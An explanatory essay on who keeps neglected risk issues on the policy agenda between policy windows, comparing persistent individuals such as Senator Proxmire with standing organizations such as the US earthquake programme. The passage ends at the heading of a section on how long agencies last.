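# Individual advocates or standing organizations: who keeps a risk issue alive between policy windows

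## What it means to keep a risk issue alive between policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a government can act. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined how health and transport issues reached the US federal agenda. Risks such as pandemics, earthquakes and advanced AI get serious political attention only occasionally, mostly during these windows. Between windows, few officials think about the risks at all, and someone has to keep working on the issue if anything is to be ready for the next one. Scholars and advocates disagree about whether persistent individuals or organizations built to outlast them do this better.

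### Kingdon's three streams

*Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, from the Global Family Research Project, defines the agenda as the list of issues to which decision makers pay serious attention. Far more problems exist than any government can attend to, and Kingdon wanted to know why some get onto the list. He started from the "garbage can" model of organizations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, and rejected the textbook account in which officials notice a problem, commission options and pick the best. In the garbage can model, problems, solutions and decision makers move around more or less independently, and decisions happen when they meet. Kingdon treated the US federal government as one very large organization of this kind and sorted its activity into three streams.

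The problem stream consists of the issues that officials have come to see as needing action. According to Stone's *Transnational Policy Entrepreneurs and the Cultivation of Influence* (2019), officials learn of problems through indicators, focusing events and feedback on existing programmes. One of her examples of an indicator is the Keeling Curve, a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that scientists have kept since the 1950s. It came to political attention in the 1990s, so a good indicator can go unheeded for decades. A focusing event works faster. It is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

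The policy stream consists of proposals. Civil servants, academics, think-tank staff and interest-group officials try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and abandon most of them. The ideas that last are technically feasible and acceptable to the people who would have to agree to them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, swings in the national mood and pressure campaigns.

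Kingdon called joining the three "coupling," and a window is the time when it can be done. According to the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which follows a summary of Kingdon, a window opens with a new problem, a new definition of an old one, or a change of government or mood. It closes when the problem seems fixed, people conclude that the effort is making no progress, the crisis passes, key personnel change, or no single alternative emerges.

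Some policy windows are predictable. Michael Howlett's quantitative work on Canada found that elections were the most frequent source of windows, and Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, uses this result against the idea that advocates can only wait for luck. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a focusing event, such as a disaster, opens a window only in some policy fields, depending partly on whether organized groups are ready to mobilize. If Birkland is right, the work people do between windows affects whether another one opens, as well as what passes through it.

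American gun policy gives a rough idea of how briefly a policy window stays open. After a mass shooting, public support for new laws can rise by up to 20 per cent, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. Few legislatures can draft, cost and pass a serious bill in that time.

### Softening up, and the person who does it

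Attention shifts quickly, but Cairney says a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. Kingdon concluded that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". By then, the proposal has to exist and officials have to be used to it.

Kingdon uses the term "softening up" for the process in which advocates repeat an argument for years, to many audiences, until officials who once found the proposal strange regard it as a normal option. Advocates also revise the proposal as critics find faults in it. A government can shorten this process by importing a measure that another country has already tested, and advocates can try to shorten it by taking the issue to a more sympathetic forum. Cairney warns against expecting much from either approach. Most countries signed up to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco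 convention, but very few had the conditions at home to adopt them when their own policy windows opened.

The policy entrepreneur does the softening up and then tries to couple the streams. Kingdon wrote that policy entrepreneurs may work in or out of government, in elected or appointed posts, in interest groups or research organizations. A passage quoted in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019) defines them by their readiness to risk their time, energy and reputation, and sometimes their money, for a possible later return. Stone relays a list of three assets that they bring: a claim to a hearing (from expertise, from office or from speaking for others), political connections or negotiating skill, and persistence, which Kingdon thought the most important.

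Kingdon found that policy entrepreneurs mattered in most of the cases he studied, but he compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they can use an opportunity but not create one. Cairney cites later studies of smaller settings, including a London mayor's road congestion charge, in which one entrepreneur could influence all three streams, though national risk policy is rarely made in such a setting.

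### The four jobs of a keeper

Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024) observe in their literature review in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that most studies of policy entrepreneurs and crises look at what the entrepreneurs do once a crisis has struck. The years before a crisis get less study, but that is when an issue needs a keeper, a person or organization that preserves its problem definition, proposals, contacts and claim on attention while public interest is low. These four jobs can be divided among several keepers.

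Holding the problem definition means keeping alive a particular account of what went wrong and what kind of failure it was. Facts alone can't do this, because the same facts usually support several accounts. In the standard case of extreme weather, Petridou and colleagues note that officials may treat each storm as an isolated accident, which reorganizing agencies can then appear to address. Åsa Knaggård uses the term "problem brokers" for people who only do this job. In Signé's summary, they work to have a matter seen as a public problem without proposing a solution. The choice of definition can also determine whether public concern has any effect. Signé describes research by Daniel Schiff on AI in which public attention on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics.

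Maintaining a worked-out proposal means revising it as laws change, costs rise and technology moves on, because a bill drafted for one decade will not fit the next. Maintaining trusted contacts also takes continual work, because the officials who knew the issue retire or lose elections, and whoever keeps the issue alive has to start again with their successors. Claiming attention means securing a small, regular place for the issue in official and public life, such as an annual report, a question at a budget hearing or an anniversary that newspapers mark. That attention gives contacts who would already take a call a reason to treat it as urgent.

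An invented example shows how the jobs differ. Suppose a dam holding back mine waste leaks into a town. The legislature holds two hearings and passes nothing, and ten quiet years follow. Then a similar dam bursts in the next province, and for about six weeks ministers want to act. A retired engineer has spent the decade insisting that the leak happened because mine owners choose and pay their own inspectors. She has a draft law that would put the inspectors on a public payroll, which she rewrote when the mining code changed and again when the finance ministry objected to the cost. She knows the mining committee's clerk and knew the previous two. Each spring she publishes the dam's seepage readings, and the local paper prints them.

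If any one of these were missing, the six weeks would go differently. Without her account of the cause, ministers may blame heavy rain and spend the money on flood walls. Without the draft, they would appoint a commission, which would report long after everyone had lost interest. Without her contacts, the draft would sit unread in a general inbox. Without her published readings, people in her province may never connect the burst dam next door with the one above their own town. The example uses one person for simplicity, but a mining-safety institute with three staff could have done all of it, or the engineer could have supplied the account of the cause while the institute maintained the draft.

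### Why nobody does these jobs by default

Some issues always have someone to keep them alive, as a subsidy for one industry has that industry to defend it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why issues differ in this way by asking who bears the costs of a proposed policy and who gains. He set out the theory most fully in the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he had sent students into government agencies for the book to test economic theories of how regulators behave. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) makes clear that Wilson classified changes in policy. He sorted them by whether their costs are concentrated or dispersed and whether their benefits are, which gives four kinds of politics. The examples in the table come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology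 and examples*.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Measures against a risk often land in the top right cell. The few who stand to lose a lot know who they are and organize without prompting, while the many who would each gain a little can leave the effort to someone else. Mancur Olson had given the general form of this argument in 1965, but taken strictly it wrongly implies that groups representing the general public should never form and that environmental law should hardly exist. Wilson's explanation, which gives the cell its name, is that such laws pass when an entrepreneur rouses people who would otherwise have stayed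 quiet, often with the help of a scandal or a disaster.

Keeping an issue alive is harder for catastrophic risks than Wilson's scheme alone would suggest. People saved by a safer dam never learn that it saved them, so even success creates no grateful constituency. A long period without a disaster also looks the same as a solved problem, and one reason policy windows close is that the problem appears to have been solved.

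Wilson's argument does not cover every risk policy, however. It fits rules for AI developers, whose costs fall on a handful of companies, and seismic retrofitting, whose costs fall on the owners of old buildings. It does not fit a vaccine stockpile, which costs each taxpayer a little and earns the manufacturers a great deal. That is client politics, and the manufacturers can pay someone to advocate for the stockpile. The argument therefore explains why restrictions lack people to keep them on the agenda better than it explains why spending is neglected.

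Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé summarizes, describe the large technology companies in AI as "super policy entrepreneurs" that act in all three streams at once by promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. A volunteer who keeps an AI safety proposal up to date is therefore competing with these companies' permanent departments.

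### Can an organization be a policy entrepreneur?

Calling a company a policy entrepreneur stretches Kingdon's term, which affects the whole dispute. Kingdon often placed his entrepreneurs inside organizations, but he was describing people. Mintrom also focuses on people, but insists that no individual can do such work alone. He adds that a collective body may qualify if it consistently trains and supports professional staff who promote new policies. His example, taken from the literature, is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

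Stone goes further and treats policy entrepreneurship as a capacity that organizations can have, and she calls organizations essential to the longevity of policy campaigns. Her main case is the International Crisis Group, which has combined field research on deadly conflicts with lobbying governments since 1995. But she also notes that one holder of an official post may use it to push a new agenda, while the next may only carry out its duties. Where that happens, the capacity belonged to the first office-holder rather than to the organization.

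Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Someone who counts the IPCC as a policy entrepreneur can accept every study that finds entrepreneurs important and still believe that organizations are better at keeping an issue alive. It helps to reserve "policy entrepreneur" for individuals, unless an author defines it otherwise, and to use "standing organization" for a body that has its own budget, staff and mandate and is meant to outlast its members. The factual question is then which of the four jobs still get done when a particular person leaves. If few or none do, the issue suffers from key-person dependence, even if many organizations list it on their websites.

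There are four views on who keeps a risk issue alive between policy windows. Some credit individuals, arguing that persistence and trust belong to people and that issues survive quiet years because somebody refuses to drop them. Others favor standing organizations, arguing that careers are shorter than the gaps between windows, so only a body with a budget and a mandate can be relied on to last until the next one. A third view is that the work is usually kept going by a team or coalition, which can continue when one member leaves. The fourth is that a person starts work on the issue and an organization takes it over, so the issue's survival depends on succession, the transfer of role, knowledge and contacts from one to the other.

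## The case for persistent individuals

The argument for individuals usually starts from Kingdon's case studies. He rated policy entrepreneurs very or somewhat important in 15 of 23 cases and unimportant in three. These ratings are his own judgement of health and transport policy. A person can also be important to an outcome but replaceable, if someone else would have done the same work.

Kingdon found three qualities in successful entrepreneurs: a claim to a hearing, political connections and persistence. An organization can have the first two as easily as a person can. A medical association's expertise and membership earn it a hearing, and its staff may have known every health minister for twenty years. Those who favour individuals base their case on persistence, which for Kingdon meant years of talks, position papers, draft bills, testimony and lunches.

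His definition of an entrepreneur suggests why a person might keep this up when an organization would not. Entrepreneurs may expect a material return, such as a job, or the satisfaction of advancing a cause, or the company of others who share it. Someone who works for satisfaction can carry on through years when nothing happens, but an organization has salaries to pay, and its funders or ministry will eventually ask what the money has achieved.

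### What a person can do that an office cannot

A person can carry an issue from one institution to another. Political scientists call this "venue shopping," and the choice of forum often depends on how the problem is defined. In Cairney's example, tobacco belongs to the health department if it is an epidemic, and to the trade and finance departments if it is a valuable commodity. A trade department has little reason to give up the issue, but a campaigner who fails there can try the health department next. Cairney warns that a successful shift takes more energy than many advocates have. He once described Scotland's ban on smoking in public places, which depended on redefining a workplace safety matter as a public health one, as potentially the first of many such shifts, but he did not see another in the next ten years.

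A person acting alone can also speak without clearance. A civil servant who thinks her agency has the wrong account of a disaster needs permission to say so in public, and an advocacy group has to consider its members and donors, but a retired engineer risks only his own reputation. This freedom is most useful for keeping the problem accurately defined, because an accurate account of what went wrong may blame someone an organization cannot risk offending.

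Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government" with their solutions until a problem comes along to which they can attach them. In one of his examples, backers of urban mass transit promoted it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a way to reduce air pollution when the environment became a public concern, and later as a way to save fuel when energy was short. The proposal hardly changed. A transport agency could have kept the plans on file throughout, but somebody had to notice that a fuel shortage had made them relevant to energy policy.

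Network research defines the connections in Kingdon's list more precisely. Christopoulos and Ingold (2015), in *Exceptional or Just Well Connected?*, found that policy entrepreneurs tend to have high "betweenness centrality," meaning they often lie on the shortest path between two other people. Suppose a city's seismologists talk to one another, as do the members of its budget committee, but only one engineer regularly talks to both groups. Most of what the committee learns about earthquakes will come through her. Those who favour individuals can fairly say that these contacts belong to the engineer, not her employer, but this also makes the city's earthquake policy a case of key-person dependence.

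### William Proxmire and the Genocide Convention

The best-known example of this kind of persistence is a US senator's campaign for the Genocide Convention, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948. The convention obliges states to prevent and punish acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jew who had fled Europe, conceived the treaty and gave the crime its name. President Truman signed it, but the Senate would not ratify it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Promise of a World without Genocide* reports that opponents feared the treaty would threaten American sovereignty and that hostile countries would use it against the United States. Lemkin died in 1959 with the treaty still before the Senate.

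William Proxmire, a Democrat from Wisconsin, took up the Genocide Convention in January 1967 at the urging of Bruno Bitker, a Milwaukee lawyer, according to the encyclopedia entry *William Proxmire*. Proxmire called the Senate's failure to ratify the treaty a "national shame" and promised to speak about it day after day. For the next 19 years he gave a speech on it during the "Morning Hour" every day that the Senate sat. The museum counts 3,211 speeches, each of them different. A speaker at a Capitol reception for him put the number above 3,300, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Proxmire Honored for Struggle to Outlaw Genocide in the U.S* (1988). He often spoke to an empty chamber. According to a tribute in the Congressional Record, published by GovInfo, the treaty's few supporters regarded it as a lost cause.

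Proxmire had help with this. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Proxmire* quotes his biographer, Kasparek, on how staff had to produce a new speech for every day of the session. Mark Shields wrote many of them in the late 1960s, and the job later passed to summer interns, whose drafts the office edited and filed. No one dared reuse an old speech, in case the senator remembered it. Proxmire was persistent, but he relied on a Senate office with paid staff and a filing system, which few advocates have. He also had allies in Senators Jacob Javits of New York and Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island.

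Proxmire's speeches to an empty room probably converted few senators directly, but they gave the treaty a regular place in the Senate's published proceedings and made clear to anyone who wanted it ratified which senator to approach. Of the four jobs, he was mostly claiming attention and maintaining contacts. The proposal needed less upkeep than most because the United Nations had already written it and because a treaty, unlike a bill, stays before the Senate when a Congress ends.

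The treaty nearly came to a vote in the early 1970s. JTA reported in *Genocide Convention Before Senate* that the Senate had set it aside on a technicality at the close of one Congress, and that Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, had promised an early vote in the next. Religious, labour and civic groups, including the major Jewish organizations, had long supported it. Even with a daily speaker, these groups' support and Mansfield's promise, ratification took more than another decade.

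The window for ratification was less of an accident than the museum's account suggests. The museum traces the breakthrough to 1985, when Ronald Reagan was about to leave for Germany to mark forty years since the end of the war. He announced that he would visit Bitburg cemetery, which turned out to contain the graves of Nazi officers, and after the outcry he put his full support behind the convention. But he had already endorsed it in 1984, after opposing it for three years. JTA's *Senate Unit Expected to Approve Genocide Convention* places the endorsement in a September speech to B'nai B'rith, a Jewish service organization, and adds that Senator Jesse Helms blocked ratification that autumn by threatening a filibuster. By the time of Bitburg, the obstacle was a group of conservative senators, and the embarrassment gave Reagan a reason to work for a treaty that he had so far only endorsed.

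On 19 February 1986 the Senate approved ratification by 83 votes to 11. It attached legal conditions that weakened the treaty's force for the United States. Proxmire reluctantly accepted them because he thought joining with reservations was better than not joining.

If Proxmire had left the Senate in January 1983 instead of winning another term, another senator would probably have brought the treaty forward within a few years. Every president except Eisenhower had endorsed it. Pell and the organizations would still have been there, and the campaign had already survived Javits's departure in 1981. Reagan would still have spoken to B'nai B'rith during an election year and gone to Bitburg the next spring. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said that Proxmire was more responsible for ratification than any other single senator, according to JTA's *Proxmire Honored for His Fight to Ratify the Genocide Treaty*.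 That may well be true, but he said it at a ceremony in Proxmire's honour, and it does not mean that ratification would have failed without Proxmire.

The effect of an earlier departure, such as Proxmire losing his seat in 1970, is harder to judge. The treaty had gone most of two decades without a champion who would raise it every day, and it might have been without one again. Reagan would then have had less reason to think of offering it after Bitburg.

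His persistence probably mattered most after the vote. The Senate's resolution barred the president from completing ratification until Congress had passed a law making genocide a crime in the United States, and the embarrassment of Bitburg was already fading. The law took more than two further years, until 1988. Reagan signed it on 4 November, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Sen. William Proxmire's Campaign Against Genocide*, and Proxmire left office two months later. Implementing laws are easy to drop once a policy window has closed, because they have few natural backers and attract little news. Had Proxmire retired after the 1986 vote, the United States could have spent years outside a treaty that its Senate had already approved.

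### Comparing places with and without an entrepreneur

One successful campaign can't show how much individuals matter in general. Researchers need to compare places where somebody championed a proposal with places where nobody did.

In *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997), Mintrom studied how school choice, which lets parents select a school for their child at public expense, spread among US states. He asked education policy experts in each state to identify the most important person advocating it. He then used event history analysis to estimate the chance that a legislature which had not yet acted would do so in a given year, allowing for other influences such as what neighbouring states had done. Mintrom found that the presence and actions of a policy entrepreneur significantly raised both the chance that a legislature would consider school choice and the chance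 that it would approve it.

The data included states that did nothing, so this is much better evidence than a collection of victories. But experts in a state that has passed a law may find it easier to name someone who pushed for it, and ambitious advocates may choose to work where they expect to win. Either would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they are. School choice also spread within a few years, so the result is little evidence of whether one person can keep an issue going for thirty years.

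Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2020) came closer to the subject of neglected risks in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting*, which surveyed state legislators about their contact with advocates of disaster preparedness. Legislators who had this contact were more likely to introduce legislation on the subject. Asking legislators is a sensible check on advocates' accounts of their own influence, but it cannot fully settle who influenced whom, since a legislator who already cares about floods will seek out people who know about them. The finding also concerns only the introduction of bills, which is a much smaller step than passing them.

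Gwen Arnold's *Does Entrepreneurship Work?* (2021) examined differences among entrepreneurs in local policy on fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing shale. Arnold surveyed municipal clerks, who see most of the people who lobby a town council, and asked them to identify and describe the local advocates. The people they described fell into groups. Highly engaged activists used many strategies and pursued several goals, while advocates were similar but used fewer strategies and pursued fewer goals. Concerned citizens showed only a few of the traits that scholars associate with entrepreneurs, and Arnold doubted whether they counted as entrepreneurs. She then compared these profiles with the clerks' ratings of who had succeeded and who had failed. Her research has linked greater success to using more strategies and pursuing more goals.

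Arnold also studied state wetland managers in *Distinguishing the Street-Level Policy Entrepreneur* (2021). Managers who introduced new practices showed greater constancy than those who did not. They also had more resources and put more work into relationships inside government, so their constancy may have come partly from having the means to continue.

Smaller comparisons have mixed results. Deserai Crow found entrepreneurs active in the Colorado communities that pursued a new kind of water right, and none in those that did not. Researchers who followed four Dutch municipalities attributed the municipalities' trouble in adopting local health policies partly to the lack of an entrepreneur. But Smith (2010) examined attempts to change the degree requirements for nurses in four US states, and found that they failed in the three states where an entrepreneur pushed for the change and succeeded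 in the fourth, which had no entrepreneur. Linda Botterill's *Are Policy Entrepreneurs Really Decisive in Achieving Policy Change?* (2013) concerns drought, a risk that governments tend to neglect once it rains. Several entrepreneurs tried and failed to win a national drought programme in the United States, while Australia adopted one without an entrepreneur.

Botterill's comparison shows that a government can sometimes act on a slow, recurring risk without a policy entrepreneur. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the American advocates may still have been useful.

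### The advocates who drop out of the record

Few studies of policy entrepreneurs are comparative. Most start with a reform that passed and work back to whoever seems to have been responsible. Suppose a hundred neglected risks each had an advocate who kept going for twenty years, and policy windows opened for five of them, leading to five laws. A researcher who started from the laws would find a persistent advocate behind each one and might conclude that persistence works, although it failed 95 times in 100. The researcher also wouldn't know how issues without an advocate fared, and so couldn't tell whether the five advocates made any difference.

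Pooling more studies does not remove this bias. *Wind(ow) of Change* (Frisch-Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, 2020) systematically reviews 229 articles published between 1984 and 2017, classifies the strategies that entrepreneurs use, and tests how those strategies relate to the entrepreneurs' characteristics. It is a useful catalogue of what researchers have seen entrepreneurs do. But if the articles mostly describe entrepreneurs who succeeded, so does the catalogue, and those who failed may have behaved in exactly the same way.

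Cairney criticizes how scholars use theory as much as how they choose cases. He cites a count of 311 studies that applied Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2014, and argues that most scholars use it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their evidence. Hundreds of case studies have therefore produced less knowledge than their number suggests. His own article has a related limit because it identifies the habits of *successful* entrepreneurs. An advocate who told a good story, had a solution ready and watched for windows could still have failed. The book chapter *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur* acknowledges that most entrepreneurs fail and that their success depends more on their environments than on their skills.

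In a study published in 2023, researchers examining fracking policy in Pennsylvania looked for the people this literature misses. They used software to extract the names of people and organizations from 3,746 articles in three local newspapers. Scores of research assistants then spent two years checking the results, which produced a list of 1,166 possible entrepreneurs. The researchers reached 996 of them by email, and 121 responded. To count as an entrepreneur, a respondent had to want to influence officials, work with at least one partner, report a relevant strategy or trait, and have made a real investment. Either five years of advocacy or advocacy a few times a month in the person's most active year counted as a real investment. Thirty-seven respondents met all four conditions.

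On average, they rated their success at getting officials to adopt policies between "not too successful" and "somewhat successful" on a five-point scale, and they rated themselves lower at persuading officials to share their views. Few of the qualities that theorists attribute to entrepreneurs were associated with success, but people who built teams, used their social skills or drew ideas from many sources reported more success in getting officials' attention. The amount of time, money or reputation they had invested made no clear difference, which is unexpected if persistence is the most important quality. But the survey relied on 37 people's ratings of their own success, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Newspapers also overlook advocates who work quietly or give up early, so this group probably leaves out many of the failures.

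If windows are rare, most advocates will fail however well they work, so a high failure rate does not show that an issue would do equally well without an advocate. Comparing similar places with and without one is more useful, and Mintrom's study did this and found an effect. Erin Merryn campaigned in one US state after another for Erin's Law, which promotes teaching to help prevent child sexual abuse. Vallett (2021) found, in *Policy entrepreneurs have more power in the policy process than we give them credit for*, that an entrepreneur's influence was the most important factor in whether state legislatures adopted the law. He adds that lawmakers who are short of resources are especially likely to listen to enthusiastic entrepreneurs. Merryn is among the most visible successes in the field, so her case doesn't represent the average campaigner, but it suggests that one person can sometimes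 matter a great deal.

Defenders can also object that these studies measure the wrong thing. A keeper's job is to have an issue ready, and an advocate may have done that perfectly even if a window never opened. The objection is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test. The absence of a law doesn't show whether a good draft was waiting, so researchers would have to measure readiness during the quiet years by checking whether a current proposal existed and whether officials knew whom to call.

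None of this work compares persistent individuals with standing organizations, so it does not show that individuals do better. Mintrom asked his experts to name a person, so any institute that paid that person's salary or wrote the briefings would not appear in their answers. When an article mentioned an organization without naming anyone in it, the Pennsylvania researchers looked up whoever was in charge and listed that person instead.

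## The case for standing organizations

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why a cause cannot rest on one person for long. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's authority: tradition, legal rules, and devotion to a person they regard as exceptional. He called the third charismatic authority and thought it unstable, because it lasts only as long as the person does and the followers keep believing.

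When a charismatic leader dies, the followers usually want to carry on because they share the ideals and some depend on the movement for a living. Weber described several ways they find a successor. They may look for someone with the right signs, consult an oracle, accept the old leader's choice, let the leader's staff choose, or turn to a relative. They may also attach the authority to a position, so that it no longer depends on who holds it. A Catholic priest can give the sacraments because the Church ordained him, whatever his personal qualities. Weber called this whole change the routinization of charisma.

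Weber was writing about prophets and warlords, and few people who testify about building codes inspire that kind of devotion. But a budget committee's trust in one engineer is also personal, and it is lost when she leaves. If the committee listens to the state geologist because of the office she holds, her successor will at least get a hearing. Routine has a drawback in Weber's account, since followers with salaries and careers lose much of their early fervour. The change from personal to official authority can also fail. In *Survival beyond succession*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) describe earlier research as inconclusive on whether an organization suffers when its founder leaves. They expected the answer to depend partly on how ideologically zealous the founder was.

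The American sociologist Philip Selznick explained why people defend an organization even when another could do its job. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he distinguished organizations that people treat as expendable tools from institutions, which people have come to value beyond the technical needs of the task. Staff build careers and identities around an institution, and outsiders come to see it as part of how things are done, so a proposal to close it meets more resistance than efficiency alone would predict.

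If Selznick is right, old and well-regarded organizations should be hard to close, and events at the US Interior Department in 1995 partly support this. According to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002), Republicans had promised to abolish three of the department's science agencies and had just won the majority that let them try. They ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency and moved most of its staff and functions to the US Geological Survey (USGS). The USGS, founded in 1879, was also on their list but survived. The Bureau of Mines, founded in 1910, lost its staff and most of its functions despite its age.

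### What an office has that a person lacks

Unlike an advocate working alone, an office usually has a legal mandate, a budget line, records, replaceable staff and a duty to report.

An office whose mandate requires it to work on a risk continues unless its opponents gather the votes to stop it, whereas an individual advocate has to decide every year to go on. Lewis found that agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up on its own authority. Closing a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, and its officials have had the chance to win support on the committees that authorize and fund it.

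A budget line pays staff through the years when nobody is interested in the issue. It also brings the issue before the legislature regularly, because an official has to explain what the money is for. It is less certain that a budget line protects an office from being closed, since opponents can find the line as easily as supporters can. Lewis compared agencies with and without their own line in the federal budget, using the line as a sign of size, and found little difference in how long they lasted.

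In a standing organization, records and replaceable staff work together. In an interview published as *Earthquakes, Minerals and Me* (Wallace 1996), Robert Wallace, a USGS geologist who helped form the national earthquake programme, remarks that younger staff seemed to believe "some magical process" lay behind it, and he sets out to trace its origins through documents instead. The younger staff had continued the work without knowing how it began, which is rather good evidence for organizations. A lone campaigner's successor who doesn't know the history may have nothing to take over.

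An annual report to a legislature may go largely unread, but it sets a date by which someone has to restate the problem and update the figures. In the invented example of the mine-waste dam, the retired engineer published her seepage readings each spring by choice, so publication could stop when she died. A dam-safety office with a duty to report would have to keep publishing them each spring.

Maintaining contacts benefits least of a keeper's four jobs from having a standing organization, because a new official who inherits a list of telephone numbers still has to earn the trust of the people on it.

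### Earthquakes and hurricanes

If standing organizations matter, a disaster should change policy more in a field that already has them. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland tested something close to this by comparing the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes are the most useful pair to compare because both recur and both are natural, so neither field starts with a company to blame.

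Birkland studied why some disasters raise attention in Congress more than others. In his model, the increase depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilize to discuss the issue, and the tone of what they say about existing policy. According to his summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, coverage and damage went with greater attention for most disasters, but the internal politics of each field also made a substantial difference. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes. In a set of lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) attributed this to earthquakes involving more politics. People in that field argued about policy, while attention to hurricanes owed less to argument.

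He then looked at what witnesses talked about when they testified to Congress. After a particular disaster, hurricane and earthquake witnesses both talked mainly about disaster relief. When their testimony concerned no specific event, hurricane witnesses still talked mainly about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, the federal effort begun under a 1977 act to limit damage from future earthquakes. So Congress was hearing about prevention in years when no earthquake had prompted the discussion.

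This is partly circular, because witnesses can't discuss a programme that doesn't exist, and hurricanes had no equivalent until Congress created a wind hazard programme in 2004, modelled on the earthquake one. But the circularity is part of the argument for organizations. Once the earthquake programme existed, it needed money and renewed authority, which gave Congress a reason to hold hearings without waiting for a disaster. This doesn't explain why earthquakes got their programme 27 years before hurricanes did.

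Birkland answers that a large professional community pressed for a national programme on earthquakes, while the community for hurricanes was small. He calls natural disaster policy a "policy without publics", meaning that no mass constituency demands it and technical experts have to advance it. Earthquake experts founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local boosters were still denying the danger. Structural engineering became a discipline between the 1930s and the 1960s, and engineers founded the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute. Research on the effects of nuclear blasts also influenced building practice. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, the National Academy of Sciences produced a huge study of it, and the first ideas for a national policy appeared. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 added to the pressure.

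California's record shows how such a community can use events that would otherwise have no effect on policy. Birkland links two of the state's 1986 laws, one on reducing earthquake hazards and one on the safety of buildings that house essential services, to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. That earthquake gave Californians no new information about their own fault lines, but the state already had a Seismic Safety Commission, set up in 1975, and engineers who could say which Californian buildings had the same weaknesses as those damaged in Mexico City.

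Birkland himself lists other differences between the two hazards that could account for much of this:

- Forecasters can warn of a hurricane, so people can prepare and evacuate. Nobody can give such a warning of an earthquake, which makes it more frightening and makes safer buildings a more obvious remedy.
- Several large earthquakes struck one state, while damaging hurricanes were fewer and more scattered.
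- Earthquake protection relies on engineering. Protection against hurricanes relies more on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular.
- Officials dealing with earthquakes had more capacity to put lessons into practice.

The concentration of earthquakes in California weakens the case for organizations the most, because it could have produced both the community and the laws. A state that suffers repeated earthquakes will train more seismologists and pass more building codes, even if the seismologists have little influence on the codes. The point about land use weakens the case nearly as much, because it suggests that earthquake experts were asking for something easier to grant. A comparison of two hazards that differ in at least five ways cannot separate these causes.

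Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, shows that a bad enough disaster can make up for a thin professional community. The storm exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code, and left insurers facing catastrophic losses. The state tightened the code and its enforcement, created a hurricane catastrophe fund and, in 1999, started a $10 million-a-year programme to reduce losses. Birkland found no other hurricane that had influenced state policy as much as the major earthquakes had.

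Nuclear power also complicates the argument. An organized anti-nuclear movement already existed when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, a student paper that summarizes a related article by Birkland, reports that the accident became the movement's rallying cry but had no real effect on policy. *After Disaster* contrasts the accident's meagre results with those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, whose visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Organization seems to help less when the other side is organized too. Earthquake scientists faced reluctant builders and boosters, but no organization defended the hazard itself.

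In *Promoting Risk* (1995), the sociologist Robert Stallings asked why the threat of a catastrophic earthquake had never aroused the public concern that crime or health care did, although much of the country could suffer one. He treated the risk as something that people have to construct through argument, and studied the people behind the earthquake programme who were making that argument. They were a small "earthquake establishment" of scientists, engineers and officials, who mostly worked in universities and government agencies and had no mass movement behind them. They kept the threat on the agenda of committees and agencies but never made it a leading public issue.

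Advocates of organizations can cite this circle as evidence, since its members had salaries, laboratories and official reasons to meet. It also kept watch over places outside California where, according to Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), professionals know of the earthquake threat but the public is much less aware of it. Yet Birkland's account of 1977 also names two individuals in the circle. Frank Press, a geophysicist, was President Carter's science adviser and a very influential advocate for earthquake science, and Senator Alan Cranston of California pressed the case in Congress. Birkland credits both the scientific groups and these entrepreneurs, and his evidence fits the view that organizations had prepared the field and well-placed individuals used the opening.

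### How long agencies last

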